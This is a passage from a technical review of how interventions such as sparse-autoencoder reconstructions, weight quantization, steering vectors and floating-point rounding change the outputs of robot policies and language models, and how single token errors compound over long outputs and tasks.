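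The disturbance is not tiny. Suppose 128 normally distributed weights share 16 evenly spaced values, as in a simple 4-bit scheme. Their range is typically about 5.2 standard deviations, so the spacing is $5.2/15 \approx 0.35$, and the typical rounding error is

$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.10$$

standard deviations. Each matrix then adds an error of roughly a tenth of its output, although trained weights can deviate from this estimate.

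*OpenVLA* tested a slightly smaller version of the model on a physical robot, with 80 attempts at each precision. The model succeeded in 71.3% of attempts with 16-bit weights, 71.9% with 4-bit weights and 58.1% with 8-bit weights. The 8-bit version was slow, producing only 1.2 actions per second for a controller designed for five, while the 4-bit version produced three. Rounding can't explain the 8-bit result, because 4-bit rounding is much coarser. On recorded data, both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions predicted tokens about as accurately as the original. The robot test was small enough to miss a 10-point loss from 4-bit weights, but it rules out a collapse like the one with SAEs.

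*QVLA* (2026) compares token and continuous outputs more directly. With AWQ, a standard method for quantizing weights, OpenVLA's success rate fell by 4.7%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell by 2.0% and 4.5% in two comparisons. A method designed for robot policies nearly eliminated the loss for both. With that method, OpenVLA also kept 99.3% of its performance when both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits.

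Some continuous policies fail under much milder quantization. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, tested four of them on LIBERO with simple rounding, but no policy that outputs action tokens. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates were:

| Policy | Original | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 90.0% | 28.9% | 0% |
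| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 74.6% | 69.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.5% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT lost most of its success with 8-bit activations because of a single matrix of 28,672 weights in its continuous output stage. That number is 4,096 × 7, so the matrix evidently converts the last hidden vector into the seven action dimensions. When Xu and colleagues kept this matrix at its original precision, success returned almost to normal, even though the other 441 layers still had 8-bit activations.

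The amount of disturbance also predicted the damage poorly. In one test on LIBERO-Spatial, Xu and colleagues quantized 126 layers of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert to 4 bits, and success fell from 99% to 7%. When they quantized 41 more layers, success rose to 70.5%, apparently because some errors offset others.

Better quantization methods prevent most of these failures. In *FoldQuantVLA* (2026), the continuous policy GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 94.9% of attempts with 4-bit weights and activations, compared with 95.8% before quantization. *Two Bits per Weight, One Demo per Task* (2026) reduced OpenVLA-OFT's weights to 2 bits and its activations to 4. The model's success rates were 19.8% and 36.5% with two existing methods, and 74.7% with a method that also corrected errors in the final actions. These differences between methods are far larger than the difference between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT under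 AWQ.

### Why these interventions worked when reconstructions failed

The direction of the change probably matters most. A steering vector for "low" or "reason" moves the model towards something it already does, so the new tokens are likely to form a sensible action. The UR5 demonstrations, for example, included low paths. An SAE reconstruction doesn't move the model towards a particular behavior, and it loses information that the policy may need to locate an object.

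The sizes of the interventions are harder to compare because most studies report a strength setting but not how much the activation changed. Still, neuron clamping and the AwareVLN vector add to the original activation, and COAST keeps most of it. The SAE tests on OpenVLA replaced the whole stream, while the Magma intervention replaced it at only one token position.

The successful edits tended to be late in the network. Editing late neurons moved OpenVLA's arm more than editing early ones, Magma's edit was at layer 25, and COAST used layer 17 for $\pi_0$-FAST on MetaWorld, the last of 18 layers if counting from zero. OpenVLA's last layer was also the only one where the policy kept a substantial success rate when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations. Late edits pass through fewer layers that could cancel or distort them.

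The contrast may come partly from what the studies measured. The SAE tests counted completed tasks, whereas Häon and colleagues' clamping tests on OpenVLA measured how far the arm moved. An intervention could make the arm move 28% farther and also make it miss every object. Comparing the success rates of the clamped and unedited policies in the same kind of runs would show whether clamping affects task completion.

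## Steered and reconstructed activations in language models

SAE reconstructions disabled OpenVLA, but in most published tests they only make language models somewhat worse at predicting text. Since language models also choose discrete tokens, this suggests that discrete outputs alone don't make a network fragile. However, these tests usually score one token at a time, which is a much easier standard to meet than requiring a robot to finish a task.

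### How much worse the predictions get

Researchers usually measure the damage under teacher forcing, using the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations of nine language models with SAE reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.080 to 0.238 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table below lists five of the nine models, and its last column converts the increase in loss into the drop in the correct token's geometric mean probability.

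| Model | Original loss | Increase with SAE | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% |

Qwen's loss rose by 0.115 nats even though its SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately and restored it exactly, the increase fell to 0.065 nats. The same change reduced the increase by at most 11% in the other eight models.

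A small increase in loss can represent a large loss of ability. *Loss recovered*, a common score, compares the effect of inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with that of setting the activations to zero, which ruins a model. If zeroing adds 8 nats to the loss, an SAE that adds 0.24 scores 97%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes a stricter measure, the training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With an SAE of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

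Replacing several layers is harder because later SAEs receive activations that earlier ones have already altered. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B with a new type of SAE, and the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 even when each SAE received the original model's activations. With those original activations, the new SAEs gave a lower loss than ordinary ones, although they explained less of the variance. As in the robot policies, variance explained was a poor measure of what the model could still do.

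An average loss also doesn't show which predictions got worse. An increase of 0.089 nats could mean that every correct token became 9% less likely, which would rarely change the top choice. It could also mean that 99% of predictions stayed the same and the loss on each of the others rose by 8.9 nats. An increase that large would reduce a correct token's probability from 90% to about 0.01%, and the model would almost certainly choose something else.

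### How often the top token stays the same

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reconstructed activations change a language model's most likely next token. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. When they replaced every feed-forward block in an 18-layer model with these predictions and left the attention blocks running as usual, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives about 50% for this kind of full replacement.

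This figure understates agreement on ordinary text, because the test included only tokens the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. A token with a probability of at least 80% leads every competitor by at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$, so the test excluded many of the choices hardest to flip. However, it covered only one token per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that reconstruction errors can compound across layers, and in free generation a changed token would also become part of the input.

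To analyze a single prompt in detail, they add the missing error back at each layer and freeze the attention patterns. The altered model then reproduces the original outputs exactly. Residual write-back uses the same principle.

An image generator, whose outputs are continuous, offers a rough comparison. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward blocks it studied in the model FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders. In a visual comparison of ten prompts, the new images kept the composition and the placement of objects but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The images were judged by a looser standard than the language model's tokens, so this result is not necessarily better than the 50% agreement. No image would have passed a test for identical pixels, and many of the language model's changed tokens may have been reasonable words.

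### Why a changed digit matters more than a changed word

Most positions in ordinary text allow many acceptable words, but a position in a calculation often allows only one digit. Suppose a model is explaining that 17 boxes of 24 pens contain 408 pens. An intervention that changes "altogether" to "overall" leaves the explanation as good as before, but one that changes 408 to 418 makes the answer wrong, along with any later step that uses it.

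Imagine an answer of 200 tokens that contains 20 essential digits, and an intervention that changes each token independently with a probability of 2%. On average only four tokens change. But the probability that all 20 digits survive is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so a third of the answers contain a wrong digit. This leaves out errors that the model notices and corrects, as well as the effect of one change on later tokens.

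Shifting a robot action to the next bin is like replacing a word with a synonym, whereas a wrong gripper command is more like a wrong digit. OpenVLA's success rate therefore needs to be compared with a language model's accuracy on complete tasks, but little published evidence of that kind exists for reconstructed activations.

The closest result comes from *Line of Sight* (2025), which tested a model that answers questions about images. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions at only the image tokens slightly reduced accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks. When every token's activations were replaced, accuracy fell to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. So a language model can collapse much as OpenVLA did, even when its SAEs achieve a competitive loss on held-out data.

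*Line of Sight* attributes the collapse to the SAEs' training data, which consisted mostly of image captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks used complex multiple-choice questions. OpenVLA's failure needs a different explanation, at least at the start of an attempt, because Jin and colleagues trained each SAE on the same tasks they later tested.

Measurements of accuracy on long answers are harder to find. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) studies a model that writes out its reasoning, but keeps the SAE's error term during interventions to avoid degrading the model. This is sensible for steering, but the experiments therefore don't show how well the model would reason on reconstructions alone.

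### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Early tests on GPT-2 suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. SAEs seemed to lose precisely the information that the model used to predict the next token.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but showed that the comparison was largely unfair. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, so they lay mostly in directions where real activations hardly vary. For a better control, they set the direction of the error to the difference between two random activations drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance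 as real ones.

These errors changed the output about as much as SAE errors of the same size, although the match varied considerably between layers and was close at layer 6. A random-error control for OpenVLA would need the same adjustment, since purely random directions could make its SAEs look more harmful than they are.

A second GPT-2 experiment also found few problems with SAE reconstructions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation gradually towards an activation from another text, and separately towards the SAE's reconstruction of that second activation. The output changed at almost the same point along both paths.

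SAE errors aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and that large SAEs reconstruct mostly the same contexts poorly as small ones do. Errors that depend on context may recur in similar contexts. In a language model, they might recur on one kind of sentence. A robot sees nearly the same image many times in a row, so the same error could push its arm the same way at every step.

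Lee and Heimersheim also varied the size of the errors. Small errors barely changed the output, while larger ones changed it roughly in proportion to their size. Discretization can't cause this plateau, because they measured the probabilities before any token was chosen, although it resembles the way a margin absorbs a small change. Part of the plateau comes from their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small change in the logits. Later layers may also cancel small errors.

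### What happens as steering gets stronger

Steering can raise the probability of a target without changing the greedy answer. Suppose a model is about to begin a sentence and gives "So" a probability of 90%, "However" 9% and "Therefore" 1%. A steering vector for formal writing adds 0, $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$ to their logits:

| Strength $\alpha$ | "So" | "However" | "Therefore" | Greedy choice |
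|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | So |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | So |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | However |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | Therefore |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% | Therefore |

At a strength of 1, the combined probability of the two formal words has risen from 10% to 49%. Measuring probabilities would show a large effect, but greedy decoding would still produce the same word. The output first changes at a strength of about 1.15, when the vector has closed the margin between "So" and "However".

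"However" also rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified language model. They gave each token $z$ a score $M(z)$, its average log-probability in contexts that show the target property minus its average in contexts that don't. In their model, steering multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each probability therefore changes at the rate

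$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,\big(M(z) - \bar M\big), \qquad \bar M = \sum_{z'} p_{z'} M(z')$$

Increasing the steering strength makes a token more likely as long as its score is above the current average $\bar M$, but it also raises that average by favouring tokens with high scores. In the example, the average passes the score of "However" at a strength of about 1.7, and "However" becomes less likely beyond that point. Only the token with the highest score keeps gaining probability indefinitely.

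Steering therefore has a useful range of strengths. Below it, the greedy output may not change. Within it, several suitable tokens compete and the context still influences the choice. Above it, the same few tokens win almost everywhere, and the text soon stops making sense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found support for them. Their theory assumes that each concept has its own set of tokens, which is rarely true of real concepts, so it explains the general shape of steering's effect better than the exact strengths at which the effect changes.

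At low steering strengths, the token probabilities shift without visibly changing the text, which discretization can explain. Discretization can't explain the collapse into repetitive text at high strengths, because the probabilities themselves concentrate on a few tokens and sampling would produce much the same text.

The theory also gives a reason to check a vector's effect on the logits before using it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplied steering directions by the unembedding matrix to measure how strongly each favoured the target token. Across five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well a concept could be steered.

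### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Many steering studies give a model a question with two answers and measure how far the probability shifts from one to the other. This score can rise without changing which answer the model chooses, and it leaves out every token other than the two answers.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared such scores with free text in four chat models, each with seven to eight billion parameters. Raj computed vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination. On new questions, the vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. That gain could mean that about one answer in eight flipped, or that nearly every intended answer became somewhat more likely but few answers flipped.

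He then had the models write answers to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Another language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered against | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed in the intended direction both ways. Steering towards refusal didn't increase it, and steering against hallucination made the rating slightly worse.

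Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. For refusal, the multiple-choice score rose a lot while the written answers showed no clear change, possibly because the probabilities moved too little to change the written output. That can't explain the sycophancy result, where the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 but the written answers became more sycophantic. The multiple-choice and written tests used different steering strengths, which may have contributed to the mismatches.

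Another of their experiments suggests why the two kinds of test can disagree. The researchers computed vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. The shift in the scores mostly followed the original letters under all five new assignments, whereas a vector that represented "expected" should have favoured whichever letter now had that meaning. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of this letter effect.

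These vectors mostly promoted an answer letter, and written answers don't contain one. On another dataset about social behaviour, the effect followed the answer's meaning instead, and in some tests of Qwen, one of the four models, it depended more on meaning than on the letter. Still, the result means that a vector can change the logits substantially and have little control over what the model writes about.

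*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports better agreement between multiple-choice and written-answer results. Averaging the differences between contrasting examples was the best method on multiple choice. It was also the best on written answers for most of the paper's datasets and second best on the others. Multiple-choice scores may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, even if they don't show how much a particular vector will change the text.

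### Steering without losing other abilities

Raj also looked for the strongest steering that left other abilities nearly intact. For each model, behaviour and direction, he chose the strength with the largest effect whose estimated loss stayed within a set limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks. He used the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so the limits were strict. He then tested the chosen strengths on new questions:

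| Allowed loss | Combinations with usable steering | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 selected settings still shifted behaviour. The settings mostly failed because the models lost too much accuracy, which narrowed the upper end of the useful range. The strict confidence intervals may also have ruled out some harmless settings.

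The benchmarks didn't protect every ability. At the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The models had to work through these problems in writing, using greedy decoding. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy loss, rose by an average of 6.63%, or about

$$\ln 1.0663 \approx 0.064 \text{ nats per token}$$

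Each setting was tested on only 64 mathematical problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. On average, though, prediction worsened slightly while correct calculations fell much more, which fits the difference between words and digits.

It also makes the SAE results look less reassuring. Reconstruction raised the loss by at least 0.080 nats in all nine of Delisle and Tan's models, more than steering did here. If steering and reconstruction affect calculations similarly, models running on reconstructions could lose a substantial part of their mathematical ability. But the two produce different errors, so this needs a direct test.

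In 12 of 288 sets of three matched written answers, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven when Raj steered against refusal and five when he steered towards hallucination. A multiple-choice test can't reveal this failure because the model doesn't have to end a written answer.

### An agent that steering did not redirect

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to change which actions the language model gpt-oss-20b chose. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then chose to move left, right, up or down.

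The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose an action immediately. The average probability of the action it eventually took rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through.

They then trained a small network on the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens before a forced choice. The network could predict how strongly the model favoured one action over the others, but it didn't identify which action the model favoured. The rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning.

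Okcu and colleagues made several changes at the same tokens and forced a choice after each one:

| Change | Intended action | Any change of action |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector associated with the intended action | 3.6% | Not reported |
| Adding a random vector of the same length | 3.6% | Not reported |
| Copying a few dimensions from another decision | 0% | Not reported |
| Copying the whole 12-token state from another decision | 20.8% | 25.0% |
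| Skipping one attention or feed-forward block | No intended action | Up to 29.2% |

The result for the whole state comes from the best layer tested. The percentages are consistent with 5, 6 and 7 out of 24 cases, and 1 out of 28 for each vector. If the samples were that small, the true rate for copying the whole state could plausibly be between 9% and 40%, and the equal rates for the two vectors could easily be a coincidence.

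Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the second most likely action was correct. When the model gave its eventual action a probability below 70%, the added sentence switched the choice every time. At 95% or above, it still did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

### Was the margin too large, or the direction wrong?

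Discretization could explain part of the failure. An action with a probability of 92% has a logit at least 2.4 higher than any alternative's, so a vector could raise the intended action's logit by 2 without changing the choice. The text experiment shows that margins matter, since the added sentence worked less often when the model was more confident.

The steering vector had the same success rate as a random vector. If it had been pushing towards the intended action, it should have flipped the closest decisions, and done so more often than the random vector. Other interventions could change the action. Adding a sentence could overcome even very large margins, and skipping a single block changed up to 29.2% of choices. Unless the small samples hid a difference, the steering vector probably pointed in a direction that had little influence on the choice.

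This wouldn't be surprising, because later layers don't necessarily use the information that can be read from an activation. The mismatch was greater here because the readout concerned decisiveness, while the steering vector was meant to select an action. Okcu and colleagues also had no vector known to work in this model, so they couldn't confirm that their steering set-up could change an action.

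The location of the intervention may have been as much of a problem as its direction. Copying the whole 12-token state doesn't depend on finding the right direction, but it still failed to produce the intended action in about four out of five cases. The action was usually determined hundreds of tokens earlier, and later layers could still read those unchanged tokens through attention. Replacing the written reasoning changed them all at once, which may be why it had a much larger effect.

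The missing measurement is how far steering moved the logit of the intended action. A substantial rise without a change of action would suggest that the shift was too small to overcome the margin between actions, while no rise would suggest a problem with the steering direction or the location where it was applied. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made this kind of measurement on a different task. It recorded the log-probability of the target answer relative to an alternative, so it could detect shifts too small to change the output.

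Copying the correct task's activation at a single layer had almost no effect on that measure, and neither did adding a steering vector as long as the natural difference between activations. Discretization can't explain this, because the result appears before any token is chosen. A much longer vector did change the answer in both models tested. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did not, so the direction mattered too. Steering worked there by changing the activation much more than it naturally varies, without recreating the state that normally leads to the answer.

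## How one changed token spreads through a long output

An intervention that flips one token also changes the input for every later token. This effect is usually hard to separate from the intervention's direct effect, because the intervention keeps acting at every step. It is easier to isolate when numerical rounding causes the flip. Rounding errors are tiny and undirected, so when one flips a token, most of the later differences come from the new token.

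### From a rounding error to a flipped token

Language models often run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format with only about eight binary digits of precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 1 to either small number first, and then adding the other, gives exactly 1, because neither small number is large enough on its own to change the rounded total.

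The order of arithmetic operations depends on how the software divides up the work. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the variation in online services to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Two identical requests can therefore get different rounding if other users were more active during one of them.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, which in exact arithmetic would always produce the same text. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". With code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

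Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at one such split. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the two were almost exactly tied at about 46.6%, and "have" won. The margin in the first run was

$$\ln\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 0.125$$

BF16 can represent logits between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If these logits were in that range, moving one of them by a single step was enough to create the tie.

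Near-ties like this one account for almost all the flips. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) examined 296 outputs that rounding had changed in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The median margin at the first changed token was 0.125 and the largest was 0.375, compared with a median of 3.12 over all tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. The internal errors were about as large in unchanged outputs as in changed ones, but the margins differed enormously.

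Rounding also affects later tokens through stored activations, which attention reads at every step. Khan and Kumar R separated this route from rounding in the current step by supplying the same earlier tokens in every test. Altered stored activations alone flipped 42 of 5,253 tokens, and rounding in the current step alone flipped 40. The two together flipped 37, so their effects aren't additive. An intervention on activations can likewise keep affecting the text for a while after a researcher switches it off.

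### How soon the outputs diverge

Khan and Kumar R compared ordinary decoding, one token at a time, with three other ways of running the same model. Each output had at most 128 tokens, and each method ran on 150 prompts:

| Change in how the model runs | Outputs that changed | Median position of first change |
|---|---|---|
| Checking four draft tokens at once | 60% | 62 |
| Padding the input to a standard length | 68% | 34 |
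| Processing four prompts together | 69% | 44 |

Repeating the ordinary method changed none of the 60 outputs tested, so these differences came from the changes in computation.

Du and colleagues found similar figures when they switched between BF16 and FP16. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59% to 70% of outputs changed, depending on the task. The median first change came after 34 to 50 tokens in most of their models. Longer outputs have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, in 12 set-ups with different processor types, processor counts and batch sizes. On 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of its outputs diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers (FP32).

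A larger disturbance changes tokens much sooner. Khan and Kumar R also simulated 4-bit weights in Qwen3-0.6B. Given the same earlier tokens, the altered model chose a different token from the original at 19% of positions. At that rate, the first change would come after about five tokens on average. The altered model disagreed with the original at 4% of the positions where its own margin was at least 2, whereas BF16 rounding changed no tokens with margins that large.

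### Length, accuracy and final answers

Once two outputs diverge, their lengths can also differ greatly. When TinyLlama solved mathematics problems with a limit of 256 output tokens, 24 of the 59 changed outputs had a different length, and the largest difference was 236 tokens.

The variation was far greater in reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues measured the standard deviation across their 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

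| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 9,349 tokens | 7,822 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 points | 211 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 119 tokens | 50 tokens |

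The top two are reasoning models. They could write up to 32,768 tokens, whereas the others had a limit of 2,048, which explains part of the difference in length. With FP32, both measures were constant for all four models.

A standard deviation of 9.15 points is very large for this test. If an independent coin toss decided each of the 30 answers, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 9.1$ points. Rounding therefore changed the score about as much as if the model had written new solutions, although an estimate from 12 set-ups is imprecise. On the set of 500 problems, where individual changes average out better, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points.

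Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 mathematical word problems and found 9 that it solved only in BF16 and 10 that it solved only in FP16, yet its overall accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems with its usual prompt format, was right in one number format and wrong in the other on only 2%.

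Changed tokens affected results much less on other tasks. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs, only 26.2% of its outputs had the same tokens in both formats, but the programs passed or failed the same tests on 97.6% of problems. In Khan and Kumar R's multiple-choice questions, the stated answer changed in only 2 of 192 altered outputs. This was a weaker test, because any answer stated before the first changed token couldn't have changed.

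Rounding flips are also unusually mild because they swap tokens with nearly equal probabilities, so the new token is often about as good as the old one. This may be why average accuracy barely changed. A stronger intervention can select a token that had a low probability in the original model, and it can push in the same direction throughout the text. Rounding results therefore show how far a small change can spread, but they probably underestimate the harm from a flip caused by an intervention.

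### What a per-token error rate predicts

Suppose each token has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that an output of $n$ tokens contains no error is

$$(1-e)^n$$

This falls quickly with length:

| Tokens | $e = 0.1\%$ | $e = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | practically 0% |

Khan and Kumar R's measurements can be used to test the formula if "wrong" means "different from ordinary decoding". On mathematics problems, checking four draft tokens at once changed 37 of 5,253 tokens (0.7%) when the earlier tokens were held fixed. At that rate, the formula predicts that 59% of 125-token outputs will change, but 41% did in a separate set of similar problems. On general-knowledge and sentence-completion questions, the rate of changed tokens was 1.9%. The formula predicts that 92% of outputs will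 change, and 80% did.

Clustering is a likely reason for both gaps. If some outputs contain several near-ties and others contain none, more outputs stay unchanged than if the same flips were spread evenly across outputs. However, the samples were small, with 73 and 60 prompts.

The formula overstates failure when errors don't matter or the model corrects them. If a share $m$ of errors would spoil the result and the model corrects a share $r$ of those, the probability of success is

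$$\big(1 - e\,m\,(1-r)\big)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, a 1,000-token output will almost certainly contain an error. But if only one error in a hundred matters and the model corrects half of those, it succeeds 95% of the time. The code results are consistent with this, since most changed tokens left the program's behaviour the same. Errors are more likely to matter in calculations, and Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times as common among flipped tokens as among tokens in general.

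The formula can also underestimate the failure rate, because one error may make others more likely. This matters for tasks that can tolerate a few errors, but it doesn't change the probability of a perfect output, since that requires no first error. Suppose an output of 1,000 tokens can tolerate one error but not two. With independent errors at a rate of 0.1%, it fails 26% of the time. If the first error raises the rate to 1% for the rest of the text, it fails 59% of the time.

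### Three feedback loops

In a robot policy, a changed token can spread in more ways than in a text. The original OpenVLA has one loop among the tokens of a single action and another that runs through the physical world:

| Loop | What the next step receives | How long an error can persist | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens within one action | Earlier tokens of the same action | At most six more tokens in OpenVLA | Later tokens can partly compensate |
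| Tokens within one text | All the text so far | Until the text ends | The model can notice the error and revise |
| Actions in the world | A new camera image | Until the attempt ends | The policy can move the arm back |

OpenVLA starts afresh for each action, so a token in one action can affect later actions only through what the arm did. At a flip rate of 0.7%, a single text of 1,400 tokens would almost certainly contain a changed token, and everything after it could differ. In 200 OpenVLA actions, which also take 1,400 tokens, about 10 actions would contain a flipped token, and the other 190 would be unaffected unless the arm's position had changed.

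OpenVLA's stall comes from the feedback loop between the policy and its environment, in which each action changes what the policy observes next. Continuous policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$ have this loop too, so action tokens can explain how an error starts or grows within one action, but not how it grows from one action to the next.

A language-model agent's earlier outputs affect its later ones because its reasoning stays in the context and each action changes the situation it sees next.

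### How mistakes add up in imitation learning

Researchers have studied the feedback loop through the world mostly in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) traces the classical analysis to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell.

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In situations the expert would visit, the learner chooses a different action with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins every remaining step. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs at most $H - t + 1$, so the expected extra cost is at most

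$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon H^2$$

With a mistake rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, the middle expression gives about 20 lost steps. Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the loss. If the learner always recovered within five steps, it would lose only about $200 \times 0.001 \times 5 = 1$ step.

The square comes partly from adding up the loss at every step. If only success or failure counts, as in LIBERO, a mistake can cause at most one failed attempt. The extra failure rate is then at most $\varepsilon H$, or 20% in this example.

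The same argument applies to an intervention if we treat the unedited policy as the expert and the edited policy as the learner. Then $\varepsilon$ is the share of actions that the intervention changes on images from unedited attempts. In Jin and colleagues' test, reconstruction at some layers lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to 0%. Over 200 steps, the bound allows a drop this large even if reconstruction changed only 0.34% of the actions. But the bound assumes that every changed action could be fatal, and Wang and colleagues' tests with inexact draft tokens showed that small flips usually aren't fatal.

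Later results give a weaker dependence on the length of the task. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarize them for a learner with $n$ demonstrations. The classical approach leads to a loss of order $H^2/n$. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that training with the log loss, the cross-entropy loss of language models, gives

$$\frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{or}\quad H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

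for experts that act deterministically or randomly, respectively. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and one of them must match the expert. Since the total reward can itself be as large as $H$, the share of it that the learner loses need not grow with the length of the task.

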